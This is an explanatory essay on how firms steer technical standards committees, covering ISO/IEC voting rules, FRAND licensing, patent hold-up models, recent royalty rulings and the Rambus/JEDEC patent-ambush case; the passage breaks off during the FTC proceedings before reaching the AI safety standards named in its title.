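# How firms steer technical standards committees toward their own methods, and what that means for AI safety standards

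## How technical standards are made and what firms gain from them

A technical standard is a document that sets out common requirements, dimensions or test methods for a product or process. Standards fix the size of A4 paper, the corner fittings of shipping containers and the radio signals that let almost any laptop join almost any Wi-Fi network. Most are voluntary, though a law, a contract or an insurer can make one hard to avoid. Committees of specialists write them inside organisations called standards bodies. The two best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva. The European Union (2012) recognises three more in its regulation on standardisation: CEN for most subjects, CENELEC for electrical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. EU law presumes that a product which follows some of these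 bodies' standards meets the legal requirements those standards cover.

### One proposal, from first form to revision

Suppose a maker of smoke alarms wants an international standard for testing how quickly an alarm responds to a smouldering fire. Its own alarms use light sensors, which tend to detect smouldering fires sooner than older ionisation alarms do. The firm would follow the procedure in the joint ISO/IEC directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), which apply from 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

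The firm cannot make the proposal itself, because companies are not members of ISO. A new work item proposal usually comes from a national standards body, which represents its country in ISO (BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany), so the firm first has to persuade its national body. The proposer nominates a project leader and should make every effort to attach a first working draft, or at least an outline. The firm's engineers are the obvious people to write it.

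The committee's participating members then vote, normally over 12 weeks. These are the countries that have committed to vote on every question and contribute to meetings; observer countries receive the papers and may comment. The proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. At least four of them must also promise to provide experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more participating members.

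A working group then writes the text. National bodies appoint its experts, who serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. The experts work by consensus and work out most of the technical content, such as which material to burn, how large the chamber should be, and how many seconds the alarm has to go off. This text goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. Countries have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. If the working group's experts agree on the text, the chair may skip the committee draft stage.

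The next version, the enquiry draft, goes to every national body, including those that never joined the committee, for a 12-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. The second condition is often harder to meet. If 30 participating countries vote 20 to 10 in favour and nobody else votes, the draft meets the first condition but fails the second, because a third of all votes are against it. Ten yes votes from countries outside the committee would reduce the negative share to a quarter, 10 votes out of 40, and the draft would pass.

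If the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry, it normally holds a final six-week vote with the same two approval thresholds; otherwise the text can go straight to publication. No technical changes are made at the final vote, and comments are held until the next review. A country can't make its yes vote conditional on amendments in either the enquiry or the final vote. A delegation that wants a smoke-alarm standard but dislikes the smoke test therefore has to accept the test or vote against the whole document. This gives the people who write the early drafts a real advantage, even if they act in good faith.

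ISO and IEC cancel a project that does not reach the final vote within 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once by up to 12 months. Under maintenance rules that ISO will apply from May 2027, a first edition can stand for up to five years before the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. A revision goes back through the drafting and voting stages. Each confirmation can last another 12 years, and a committee can confirm a standard any number of times. A test method that gets into the first edition can therefore stay there for decades.

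### What consensus means

Until the enquiry vote, the committee advances by consensus, which ISO/IEC define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition". Sustained opposition prevents consensus only if it concerns a substantial issue and comes from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity.

The committee's leadership decides whether an objection meets that description and, case by case, which interests count as concerned. Objectors have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto. If one rival alarm maker dislikes the smouldering test, the chair can record the objection and carry on. If every maker of ionisation alarms objects, the chair probably has to try in good faith to resolve the objection, but does not necessarily have to succeed. When the chair is in doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote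 of the participating members can settle the matter.

### Who takes part and who votes

Standards bodies fall into three broad groups according to whether their members are countries, companies or individuals. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets out the voting rules for CEN and CENELEC. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015) describes those for 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile-phone networks.

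| Body | Who decides | What a draft needs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, IEC | National bodies, one vote each | Two-thirds of participating members' votes; at most a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | National bodies | 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the population of those voting |
| CENELEC | National bodies | A simple majority of votes, and 71% of votes weighted by country |
| 3GPP | Companies and other organisations | Consensus, or 71% in a vote |
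| IETF | Any individual who takes part | "Rough consensus", as the chair judges it |
| IEEE (groups with individual members) | Individuals | 75% of yes and no votes |

In ISO, IEC and CEN, the members are national standards bodies, so a company takes part indirectly. It joins the national committee that settles its country's position and asks the national body to appoint its engineers to working groups. National bodies are supposed to take account of all domestic interests, and how well they do so varies. International associations can obtain liaison status, which lets them comment and, in most cases, send experts, but not vote. The liaisons ISO lists for the ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, a consortium with many AI firms among its members.

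A vote in CEN or CENELEC commits national bodies to more than a vote in ISO. Once a European Standard passes, they must adopt it word for word, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. While the work is under way, they also agree not to publish competing standards. Following a 2022 change in EU law, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* provides for two counts on standards requested by the European Commission, one of all members and one of "blue-type" members, mainly the EU's own national bodies. If the results differ, the blue-type count decides.

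Many European Standards start as international ones. According to CEN-CENELEC, 11,432 of the 22,809 in force at the end of 2025 were identical to ISO or IEC standards. If a firm gets its method into an ISO standard, Europe may adopt it too, with little further drafting.

ETSI admits companies directly as members. For formal European Standards it also uses weighted national votes, which a separate annex to its rules covers (ETSI, 2026). 3GPP, which began in 1998 and now joins seven regional telecoms bodies, relies on company members for nearly all its technical work. According to Baron and colleagues, a new feature needs four member organisations that promise to work on it. Firms then submit technical papers called contributions. Anyone at the meeting may object to a contribution, and its author then has to negotiate with the objector and revise it, sometimes several times. The chair calls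 a vote only if that fails.

Members gain the right to vote by attending two meetings and lose it if they miss three in a row. Each working group meets six to eight times a year on different continents. Large firms can easily afford to attend, but consumer groups and university departments usually cannot.

**Individual members.** The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet, has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and participants speak for themselves. Many groups at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) work similarly, including 802.11, which wrote the Wi-Fi standards, though individuals in that group earn a vote by attending. Employers still pay most of the salaries and air fares, so individual membership may change little beyond whose name is on the vote.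 DeLacey and others, in a 2006 study cited by Baron and colleagues, described the important role of companies' vested interests in the 802.11 group.

### Patents inside standards

Sometimes the best method for a standard is patented. A patent is standard-essential if anyone who follows the standard must use the patented invention. For example, if a smoke alarm standard permits only a smoke chamber that one alarm maker has patented, every rival needs a licence from that maker. ISO and IEC do not object in principle to including patented inventions in a standard where technical reasons justify it.

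ISO and IEC attach conditions to the use of patented methods in their standards. Everyone who helps to prepare a standard must tell the committee about relevant patents they know of. The patent holder is then expected to declare that it will license anyone in the world on "reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". Without that declaration, the committee cannot include the method unless the ISO or IEC governing board authorises it. Most of the industry calls this promise FRAND, for fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, though Americans often drop the "fair" and write RAND. The owner promises not to refuse a willing licensee, charge an unreasonable price or favour one licensee over another in the same position.

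The patent owner's promise to license does not set a price, which ISO/IEC leave the parties to negotiate outside the committee. This makes hold-up possible, in which the owner bases the price on what it would cost to abandon the standard rather than on what the invention is worth. Baron and colleagues note that some other bodies avoid the question of price because their participants give up their patent rights in whatever they contribute.

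### What a firm can gain

Royalties are the most visible gain, and standards bodies deliberately allow them to reward firms for pooling their research. Baron and colleagues quote a consultancy's estimate that the mobile industry took in almost $3.3 trillion in 2014. Only part of that comes from devices that need patent licences, but even a small percentage of that part is a large sum.

A firm without patents can still gain a head start. If the committee adopts a test that the firm's alarms already pass, the firm can sell compliant alarms on the day the standard is published, while competitors are still developing theirs. Taking part helps even if the firm doesn't change the text. CEN and CENELEC, for example, keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate in the work, so participants can see the requirements coming long before competitors who don't take part.

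A closely related but more defensive motive is to avoid redesign. An established manufacturer with ten million alarms in production may care little about which test the committee chooses, as long as it does not have to retool. Such firms often resist any change, including improvements.

A firm may also want a requirement because it is expensive to meet. If a long certification procedure costs the market leader 10 cents an alarm and a small competitor two dollars, the leader can benefit even though its own costs have risen. To outsiders, this looks like a company asking for tougher safety rules, and sometimes that description is accurate.

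Firms can also gain from a weaker rule, such as one that gives an alarm 90 seconds to sound where 40 would be feasible. I think this is the most important motive to remember because it changes who has a reason to object. With the other four, one firm's gain is usually a competitor's loss, and the competitor probably has an engineer at the meeting. A lax limit can suit every manufacturer at once. Householders lose, but few of them go to committee meetings.

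### Telling steering from taking part

Firms can make all these gains without behaving badly. The people who know most about a technology usually work for companies that sell it, so a committee needs members who stand to profit from the result if it is to write good standards. ISO/IEC require chairs, working-group convenors and project leaders to set aside their national position, but those clauses do not mention an employer's position. Research on standards has the same problem. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* gives a useful account of the procedure because its writers know it first-hand. But when it describes the procedure as "consistent and objective", readers should consider that two of its three writers worked at Qualcomm, which earns large sums from patents on mobile standards.

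A firm has steered a standard when the outcome differs from what informed, disinterested members would have chosen. Such members would know what the firm knew at the time, including its patents and test data, but would have no financial stake in the choice. The presence of interested firms, or even their success, is therefore not in itself evidence of steering.

If the alarm maker's smouldering test wins because it predicts real fires best, the firm has not steered the standard, however much it earns. The firm has steered it if the test wins because the firm kept quiet about a patent when an equally good free test was available. Steering does not depend on whether anyone broke a rule. A lax time limit can result from steering even if every vote followed the rules, while a firm that breaks the rules to win a vote for the best method has misbehaved without changing the outcome.

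Nobody can observe the imaginary committee, so the test has to rely on indirect evidence. Useful evidence includes the alternatives the real committee rejected and its reasons, independent measurements of how those alternatives performed, what members did once a hidden fact came out, and what bodies with a different membership chose for the same problem. The rate at which a committee accepts a firm's proposals is much less useful. Baron and colleagues suggest that comparing these rates across firms in 3GPP may shed light on fairness, but a high rate could reflect either influence or better engineering.

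Disinterested experts also disagree with each other, so where several answers are defensible, a firm can nudge a committee from one to another without the test detecting it. The test works best on large departures and on cases where somebody later opened the files.

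## How a patent in a standard becomes bargaining power

A patent alone gives its owner limited power over price, because buyers can often do the same job another way. A standard can rule out the alternatives, which makes hold-up possible. Economists have modelled how much a patent owner can gain from hold-up.

### The price before and after adoption

In the simplest version, the price depends on three quantities. The value v is how much more the patented method is worth, per unit sold, than the next-best alternative. The switching cost s is what a user would spend per unit to change methods after adoption. The share b, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gain from a deal that the patent owner keeps, and it is 0.5 when the two sides are equally skilled bargainers.

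Suppose the smoke-alarm committee is choosing between a patented smoke chamber and a free one. Before the vote, an alarm maker that can't agree on terms with the patent owner can use the free chamber and lose only v, the extra value of the patented one. A licence is therefore worth v to the maker, and if the owner's share of that value is b, the royalty is bv.

After the vote, the makers buy moulds, redesign their cases and pay for certification. A maker that can't agree terms now loses the better chamber, worth v, and has to pay s to switch. A licence is therefore worth v + s to it, so the royalty rises to b(v + s). The increase, bs, doesn't depend on how good the chamber is.

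With invented figures of v = $1, s = $9 and b = 0.5, the royalty is $0.50 an alarm before the vote and $5.00 after it. After the vote, the maker pays five times what the chamber is worth to it because refusing would cost $10.

| Patented chamber | v | s | Royalty before | Royalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better, costly to leave | $1 | $9 | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| No better, costly to leave | $0 | $9 | $0 | $4.50 |
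| Much better, cheap to leave | $4 | $1 | $2.00 | $2.50 |

A patent that adds nothing earns $4.50 if it gets into a standard that is costly to leave. A much better invention earns less than that in a standard that is cheap to leave. The owner of a mediocre patent may therefore get a better return from spending money to influence the committee than from spending it on research.

There is a limit to the royalty the formula can give, because a maker without a licence can stop selling alarms and lose only its profit on them. If it earns $6 per alarm before royalties, a licence is worth at most $6 per alarm to it, and the royalty in the main example falls from $5.00 to $3.00.

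Standards tend to make switching to another method expensive. An alarm maker can't switch alone, because its alarms would no longer comply. The committee has to revise the standard, and every manufacturer has to follow. *Rambus* (Glazer and Drennon, 2007), a paper by two US Federal Trade Commission officials on a dispute over memory chips, describes firms in this position as locked in and unable to negotiate a reasonable royalty on equal terms.

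*Standard Setting, Patents, and Hold-Up* (Farrell, Hayes and colleagues, 2007) contains the best-known version of the argument for standards. Patent holders gain bargaining power because firms make investments specific to a standard before settling what they will pay for the patents in it. A fair price is therefore roughly the one that competition between methods would have produced before the vote.

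Manufacturers on the committee have less incentive to insist on such a price than one might expect, given that they will be paying it. If every alarm maker pays the same $5.00, they can all add most of it to the retail price without losing sales to a rival. Householders then pay much of the overcharge.

### What the threat of a lawsuit adds

Lemley and Shapiro's *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (2007) drops the simple formula's assumption that every patent would hold up in court. In their model, the fair benchmark is strength × b × v, where strength is the probability that a court would find the patent valid and infringed. For a feature worth $1 a unit (v = $1), with equal bargaining skill (b = 0.5) and a 40% chance of winning in court, the benchmark is $0.20 a unit.

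An owner that wins may also get an injunction, a court order to stop selling the infringing product, including the parts the patent doesn't cover. Lemley and Shapiro take a product with a $10 margin and suppose that an injunction would make the maker lose a tenth of its lifetime sales while it redesigns. The threat of those lost sales raises the royalty 90% above the benchmark. If redesign costs a fifth of the feature's value, that adds another 20% of the benchmark, so the maker pays about $0.42 instead of $0.20. If the feature were no better than a free alternative, the benchmark would be zero, but with the same lost sales and dollar cost of redesign, the royalty would still be $0.24.

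Those overcharges are much smaller than the tenfold jump in the smoke-alarm example, mainly because their example assumes that redesign is cheap. They point out that redesigning a standard can be extremely expensive or practically impossible, even if the committee could easily have chosen something else at the start.

Lemley and Shapiro also conclude from their model that disclosing patents before a standard is adopted does not protect manufacturers from the owners of weak patents. If an owner reveals a doubtful patent before the manufacturer has designed anything, the manufacturer can avoid the patent only by giving up the feature for certain, even though the patent might have failed in court. Where early talks help the manufacturer at all, it still pays as if the patent were sure to survive. For a patent with an even chance of surviving, that is twice the benchmark royalty.

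They cite the real case of the BlackBerry, whose maker paid $612.5 million in 2006 to settle a patent suit after a jury had awarded about $33.5 million. They acknowledge that the comparison exaggerates, because the award covered only part of the patents' remaining life. The case also concerned one company's email service, which the company could in principle have redesigned without asking a committee.

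*Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, a reply published in 2008, objects that the model gives all the bargaining power to the patent owner. This seems wrong, since the percentage overcharge is the same for any value of b. The reply's objection to the benchmark is better. Inventors spend money on research before anyone knows whether it will work, while users can wait and see. A benchmark that ignores the value of waiting is probably too low, which makes the overcharge look too high. The original work was also funded by Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP, all of which sell complex products that a single outside patent could stop.

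### Many owners, one product

A smoke alarm might contain a handful of patented features, but Lemley and Shapiro report that researchers had identified thousands of patents as essential to third-generation mobile phones. Each owner negotiates separately, and the manufacturer has to pay the combined royalties, a buildup called royalty stacking.

In one illustration, a product sells for $40, costs $10 to make before royalties, and uses ten patents that each add $1 of value. If each patent has a 40% chance of being found valid and infringed in court, and the parties bargain equally well, the benchmark royalty is $0.20 per patent, or $2.00 in total. But the manufacturer would keep producing until royalties used up its $30 margin, so each owner could charge up to $3.00, fifteen times the benchmark. A manufacturer that expected this would probably never develop the product.

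Total royalties grow more slowly than the number of patent owners, because each royalty shrinks the margin that the next owner can threaten. But separate owners still set their royalties too high. When one raises its royalty, the retail price rises and sales fall, and the other owners bear most of that loss. A single owner would bear all of it and so would charge less. In a simple version of the model, output with three separate owners is half of what one company owning all three patents would choose.

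The owners could therefore gain by licensing their patents together at one price in a patent pool. But Lemley and Shapiro cite research on nine pools which found that in some of them half to two-thirds of eligible owners stayed out. An owner with one or two patents may do better by negotiating alone than by taking a small share of the pool's income.

### Looking for hold-up in prices

Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-up*, looked for evidence of hold-up in American price statistics. They reasoned that excessive royalties discourage manufacturers from investing. If hold-up were common and severe, products that depend on standard-essential patents should therefore improve more slowly than similar products, and their quality-adjusted prices should fall more slowly.

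The study counted a product as dependent on standards if its core functions have to work with other firms' devices and a formal body sets standards for that. Seven product groups qualified: telephone equipment, televisions, laptops, desktop computers, and video, audio and photographic equipment. From 1997 to 2013, their quality-adjusted prices fell by an average of 14% a year relative to inflation. Audio equipment prices fell most slowly, by 7% a year, while laptop prices fell by 31%. Prices of new cars, which use thousands of patents but rarely need to work with other makers' cars, fell by less than 3% a year. The price of electricity, which the study used as a textbook hold-up industry, barely changed.

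To test whether better chips explained the faster improvement in electronics, Galetovic and colleagues compared the seven groups with digital products that depend much less on shared standards, such as watches, coin-operated gaming machines and test equipment. The seven groups improved two to four times as fast. Between 2004 and 2013, laptop and desktop prices also fell about 25% a year, against 14% for mainframes and servers.

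Their other test used *eBay v. MercExchange*, the 2006 US Supreme Court ruling that an owner who wins a patent case is not automatically entitled to an injunction. The ruling mostly weakened owners that license patents but don't make products. If injunctions had been holding back standardised electronics, prices there should have started to fall faster than elsewhere after 2006. The estimated effect had the opposite sign from what the hold-up theory predicts and was statistically insignificant. It stayed that way when the researchers removed earlier trends, kept only digital products in the comparison group, or dropped products one at a time.

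Critics reply that nobody can observe how fast phones would have improved without hold-up, according to an article defending Galetovic's work by the economics consultancy Compass Lexecon (2022). The price comparisons do have this weakness. Comparing more similar technologies, such as laptops and mainframes, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because standards may flourish in the fields where progress is easiest.

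A one-off charge is also hard to detect in a price trend. Suppose hold-up added 5% to the price of a phone in one year and the extra charge never grew. With prices falling by 14% a year, about four months of the usual decline would offset it. The study is therefore better evidence on whether hold-up slows innovation than on whether patent owners collect too much.

The test based on the *eBay* ruling addresses the missing comparison more directly, but it has limits. The ruling did not bind the US International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports, or German courts, where injunctions remained easier to get. A statistically insignificant result from a small set of products also can't rule out a moderate effect.

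Hartline and Barblan (2016), in *Debunking the Royalty Stacking Theory*, concluded from data on the mobile industry that none of the predicted harm to competition had occurred. Galetovic and Haber later criticized the theory itself, partly for assuming that standard-essential patents add little or no value to the markets they help create. The basic formula doesn't need that assumption, because the overcharge *bs* doesn't depend on how valuable the invention is.

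Together, this work is good evidence that hold-up has not crippled the electronics industry, but much weaker evidence that individual owners don't charge more than their inventions are worth. The narrower claim matters more for steering, because a firm that expects a few extra cents on every unit has a reason to lobby a committee, even if the industry as a whole doesn't slow down.

### Users who delay or refuse to pay

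Patent owners, for their part, complain of hold-out, in which a user adopts the patented method, keeps selling, and delays or refuses payment. An owner can't stop deliveries the way a supplier of smoke chambers can. Anyone can read the standard and build the product, so the owner has to find the user, prove infringement and sue, often in several countries.

To use invented figures again, suppose a user owes a royalty of $0.50 a unit and expects the patent owner to eventually recover it on 60% of units. If a court will order only the royalty already owed, waiting costs the user an average of $0.30 a unit plus legal fees. The user therefore saves money by waiting as long as the fees are below $0.20 a unit. A large manufacturer can spread those fees over millions of units, while a small inventor may run out of money first.

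Galetovic and colleagues cite several economists who think manufacturers are usually the stronger side after a standard is adopted, because of their legal budgets and buying power. The threat of an injunction discourages hold-out, where a manufacturer delays or refuses payment, by making delay expensive, but the same threat drives hold-up. Weakening injunctions therefore helps both the alarm maker that would otherwise pay $5.00 for a $1 chamber and the one that never intended to pay. A court often can't tell which kind of user it is dealing with until it has decided what a fair price would have been.

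### Why a FRAND promise leaves the price open

A FRAND promise doesn't set a price, so the owner of the smoke chamber patent could sincerely promise reasonable terms while the committee is choosing and still ask for $5.00 afterwards. *Much Ado About Hold-Up* (2019) points out that an owner bound by such a promise may still seek more than its technical contribution is worth, and that a manufacturer may have little choice but to use a widely adopted standard.

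A "reasonable" price could mean what a licence would have sold for before the standard was adopted, or what other firms have paid. But those firms may have signed under the threat of an injunction, so the prices they paid may already reflect hold-up. Another approach starts with a reasonable total for all the patents in a product and gives each owner a share. That limits stacking, but someone has to choose the total and then decide how many of the patents are really essential.

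"Non-discriminatory" is no easier to apply, because a company that buys licences for 200 million phones will expect a discount that a company selling one million will consider discriminatory.

Committees could ask patent owners to name a maximum price before the vote. Most do not, partly because competitors who discuss a supplier's price together risk acting like a buyers' cartel. Galetovic and colleagues also cite work arguing that prices fixed at that stage would be too low and discourage research. Courts therefore end up deciding the price, usually years after the committee has finished.

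### Courts and governments in 2025 and 2026

Courts can differ widely on the price of the same patent licence. In the spring of 2026, courts in England, Germany and China ruled within two days of each other on the terms of Samsung's worldwide licence to patents held by the Chinese phone maker ZTE. According to the law firm WilmerHale's survey of such cases, *FRAND Quarterly* (2026), the English court set Samsung's payment at $392 million, while the Munich court indicated that it would have chosen $640 million.

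Much of the difference came from the method. The English judge started from a licence that ZTE had granted Apple in 2020 and raised the rate, because ZTE had negotiated under pressure from US sanctions and with little experience of licensing 5G patents. The judge refused to use Samsung's licences with Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital as benchmarks, partly because the threat of injunctions had probably inflated their rates.

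The Munich court started from a total royalty of 8% of a phone's price for all its cellular patents, without citing evidence for that figure. On an average phone price of $170, that is $13.60. ZTE's share of the patents was 5.7%, which gave about $0.77 a phone before adjustments, including a 30% discount for Samsung's large volume and a 10% increase for its conduct in the negotiations. The 2020 Apple licence was not in evidence, since the claimant largely controls what a German court sees in these cases, but the court still dismissed it as a benchmark. The two courts also disagreed about whether an earlier agreement already covered some of the patents.

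Judges within one country can disagree widely about what a patent royalty should be. In a case between the patent owner Optis and Apple, the English trial judge awarded $56.43 million, and in 2025 the Court of Appeal raised the award to $502 million, almost nine times as much. The UK Supreme Court set both figures aside on 2 December 2026, and the High Court now has to work out the royalty again (McDermott, 2026, *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*).

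Court procedure affects bargaining power while a case is pending. English courts have started to declare what an interim licence should cost, so that a company using the patent pays something and can keep selling until the final ruling. They did this in 2026 for Warner Bros. Discovery and Paramount in a dispute with Nokia. An interim licence can keep the user from delaying payment and the patent owner from using the threat of an immediate sales ban to raise the price. Courts in Delhi have ordered users to put up security during a case.

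The UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2026 that a firm seeking a licence can challenge a patent pool's rates as well as a single owner's. The ruling "shifts balance towards implementers", meaning firms that use the patents, according to a description quoted in the headline of World IP Review's *Tesla eyes 5G rollout in UK*. An English Court of Appeal ruling may help patent owners. According to WilmerHale's *English Court of Appeal Approves Choice of Arbitration as Global (F)RAND Venue* (2026), the court accepted private arbitration as a way to settle worldwide terms when the patent owner asks for it. One chamber of the Munich court has published its own FRAND guidelines. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Munich's FRAND Guidance Deepens Divide In SEP Framework* think these may widen the gap between European courts.

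The European Commission tried to address some of this by law. Its April 2023 proposal would have created a public register of standard-essential patents, with experts checking a sample of them, and required up to nine months of conciliation on FRAND terms before most lawsuits. The European Parliament supported the plan in 2024, but the member states never agreed on a position. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Parliament voted that November to challenge the withdrawal in the EU's Court of Justice.

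In October 2026 the British government also decided against most compulsory measures. It rejected mandatory patent disclosures, a new track for setting rates, and restrictions on injunctions, according to C4IP (2026), an American group that campaigns for strong patent rights and welcomed the decision. The government will still explore guidelines meant to make licensing more transparent, along with "court-anchored" proceedings to determine FRAND terms (Brachmann, 2026, *UK Government to Explore 'Court-Anchored' FRAND Determination Proceedings for SEP Infringement Cases*).

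## Rambus and the memory-chip standards

Rambus is an American company that designs computer memory and earns its money by licensing patents rather than making chips. In the 1990s it sat on a committee of JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, while rewriting its pending patent applications to cover the chips the committee was designing. Once manufacturers were using the standards, Rambus asked them for royalties. The case became the best-known example of patent ambush, in which a firm keeps quiet about a patent while a committee adopts the patented method, then enforces the patent.

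American courts and officials disagreed for years about whether Rambus had broken any law. Their disputes put many of the company's internal e-mails on the public record. The fullest account is Harbour's *Opinion of the Commission*, a 2006 ruling of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law.

### The 1990 application

By the late 1980s, processor speeds were increasing faster than the speeds of the memory chips that supply processors with data. Michael Farmwald and Mark Horowitz invented a faster design for dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the main memory in most computers, and founded Rambus to sell it. They filed a patent application on 18 April 1990 that contained a 62-page description and 150 claims.

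Claims are the numbered sentences in a patent that define what nobody else may make or sell without a licence. While an application is pending, the applicant can rewrite its claims or split off new applications with different claims. The new claims keep the original filing date if the original description supports them. Rambus could therefore look at a chip designed in 1993 and write a claim covering it with a 1990 filing date. According to Harbour, none of the 150 original claims covered the chips that JEDEC later standardised.

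Rambus first tried to license its own complete memory design, RDRAM. Manufacturers chose JEDEC's designs instead, partly because of the RDRAM royalties. Rambus attended a JEDEC meeting as a guest in December 1991 and joined in February 1992. The committee was then drafting the standard for SDRAM, a memory chip that runs in step with the computer's clock. JEDEC adopted that standard in May 1993 and published one for a faster successor, DDR SDRAM, in 1999. Rambus later claimed that its patents covered four technologies in these standards.

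| Technology | What it does | Other methods available | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable CAS latency | Lets the computer set how many clock cycles the chip waits before it releases the data requested | A fixed wait; a fuse on the chip; dedicated pins | SDRAM, DDR |
| Programmable burst length | Lets the computer set how much data the chip sends in reply to one command | A fixed length; a long burst that the computer cuts short | SDRAM, DDR |
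| Dual-edge clocking | Moves data on both the tick and the tock of the clock, which doubles the amount per cycle | A single-edge clock at twice the frequency; alternating between groups of chips | DDR |
| On-chip PLL/DLL | Uses a circuit on the memory chip to align its internal clock with the computer's | The same circuit on the memory module or controller; a separate timing signal sent with the data | DDR |

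The programmable features had an obvious attraction for JEDEC's members, because a manufacturer could sell one chip for many kinds of computer.

### Rewriting the claims

In March 1992 Rambus's outside patent lawyer, Lester Vincent, warned the company that it might lose the right to enforce its patents if it led JEDEC to think it wouldn't. He thought this was less clear if Rambus merely stayed silent. That June the chief executive, Geoff Tate, circulated a business plan. Rambus believed SDRAM infringed some claims it had already filed, and it planned to file more and then ask every SDRAM manufacturer for fees and royalties.

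The same summer, JEDEC polled its members on a proposal for programmable latency and burst length, and asked on the ballot whether they knew of any relevant patents. Rambus mentioned none and voted against the proposal for technical reasons, such as too few power pins.

Richard Crisp, the engineer who represented Rambus at JEDEC, was also helping to draft the patents. In September 1992 he asked Vincent for more claims that would "cause problems with synch DRAM". On 17 May 1993, a week before JEDEC's council adopted the SDRAM standard, Rambus filed an amendment on programmable latency that one of its engineers described as "directed against SDRAMs". Years later, that engineer concluded that the claims were narrower than he had thought.

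The committee then moved on to the next generation of chips. In May 1995 Crisp advised his managers against alerting JEDEC to "a potential problem they can easily work around". That October, Rambus filed patent claims on the on-chip clock circuit. A week later JEDEC sent it a survey on whether future chips should include such a circuit and use both edges of the clock. Rambus didn't reply. At the December meeting another member, MOSAID, disclosed its own patent application on such circuits, and Crisp still didn't mention Rambus's claims.

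Rambus did make some disclosures. In September 1993 it told JEDEC about its first issued patent, which had essentially the same description as the 1990 application but no claims that covered SDRAM. In 1995, when the committee asked about patents on a different memory design, Rambus replied that its silence at meetings was neither an endorsement of a proposal nor a statement about infringement. The company later argued that these episodes had put JEDEC on notice. Harbour called Rambus's answers evasive and misleading.

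Rambus stopped attending JEDEC meetings after December 1995, on legal advice, and resigned in June 1996. Its resignation letter came with a list of its patents that left out the one on dual-edge clocking, the only issued patent that Rambus thought covered JEDEC's work. Crisp continued to receive news of the committee from informants, one of whom he called "deep throat", and Rambus used it in drafting further patent claims. In February 1997 Tate told colleagues not to warn customers that DDR might infringe, because "our leverage is better to wait".

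In 1999 Rambus began asking the major chip makers for licences, and in 2000 it sued Hitachi and Infineon. Tate reported that by November 2000 companies with more than 40% of the SDRAM and DDR market had accepted licences. *U.S. and E.U. Antitrust Enforcement Efforts in the Rambus Matter* (Tallman, 2012) reports that Rambus expected to earn between several hundred million dollars and $2.5 billion in royalties in 2005.

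### JEDEC's policy in court

Infineon responded to the lawsuit by accusing Rambus of fraud, and a Virginia jury agreed in 2001. The court ordered Rambus to pay $3.5 million in punitive damages and later cut the amount to $350,000, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2003). The trial judge set aside the verdict on DDR because Rambus had left JEDEC before formal work on that standard began. Rambus appealed the rest to the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases.

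Silence is fraud in Virginia only if the silent party had a duty to speak, so the appeal depended on what JEDEC required of its members. JEDEC's 1993 manual instructed committee chairs to remind participants of their obligation to report any patents or pending patents "that might be involved in the work". At meetings, members instead saw a slide saying that a committee could not consider a standard that called for a patented item unless it had the relevant technical information and the patent's owner agreed to license it free or on reasonable terms.

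The majority in *Rambus Inc. v. Infineon Technologies AG* (Rader, 2003) found no text that directly obliged members to disclose anything. Because members had behaved as though they had a duty, the judges accepted that one existed and worked out its limits from the testimony. The duty covered only patent claims that a manufacturer would reasonably need to license in order to follow the standard. It began when formal work on that standard began and didn't extend to plans for future claims.

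The judges then compared Rambus's pending claims with the SDRAM standard. Each claim that might have mattered required something the standard didn't use, such as a single set of wires to carry addresses, data and control signals together. Rambus therefore had no duty to disclose them, and the court overturned the fraud verdict by two votes to one. Rambus had believed that its claims covered SDRAM, but the majority held that its beliefs were irrelevant. On this reading, a member had to disclose claims that already covered the draft, but could keep quiet about claims it was still trying to write and file them after it left. Between 1997 and 1999, Rambus filed the applications for all four patents in the Infineon suit.

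Rader blamed JEDEC for "a staggering lack of defining details" in its policy. The policy did not say what members had to disclose, when, how or to whom, and this vagueness helped Rambus because proving fraud requires clear and convincing evidence. A JEDEC list of disclosures from more than 50 companies showed 60 patents but only five patent applications. The majority took this as a sign that members understood the duty to disclose narrowly, though it could also mean that many members ignored it.

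Judge Sharon Prost dissented. The jury had heard Crisp admit that he used what he saw at JEDEC meetings to help draft patent claims, and she thought the jurors were entitled to call that fraud. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in *Infineon Technologies AG v. Rambus, Inc* (2003), which left the majority's decision in place.

### The FTC's either-or

The FTC had opened its own case in 2002. An administrative judge at the agency dismissed it in 2004, finding that Rambus owed its position to superior technology. In July 2006 the commissioners unanimously reversed him. They accused Rambus of a deceptive course of conduct, so they didn't have to show that it had broken a particular JEDEC rule, and they needed only to find the deception more likely than not. They also had testimony from about 30 industry witnesses outside Rambus, while the record before the Federal Circuit had two,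 not counting the parties' own people and experts. Many of the 30 said JEDEC expected members to disclose patent applications, and several said this included planned changes to those applications.

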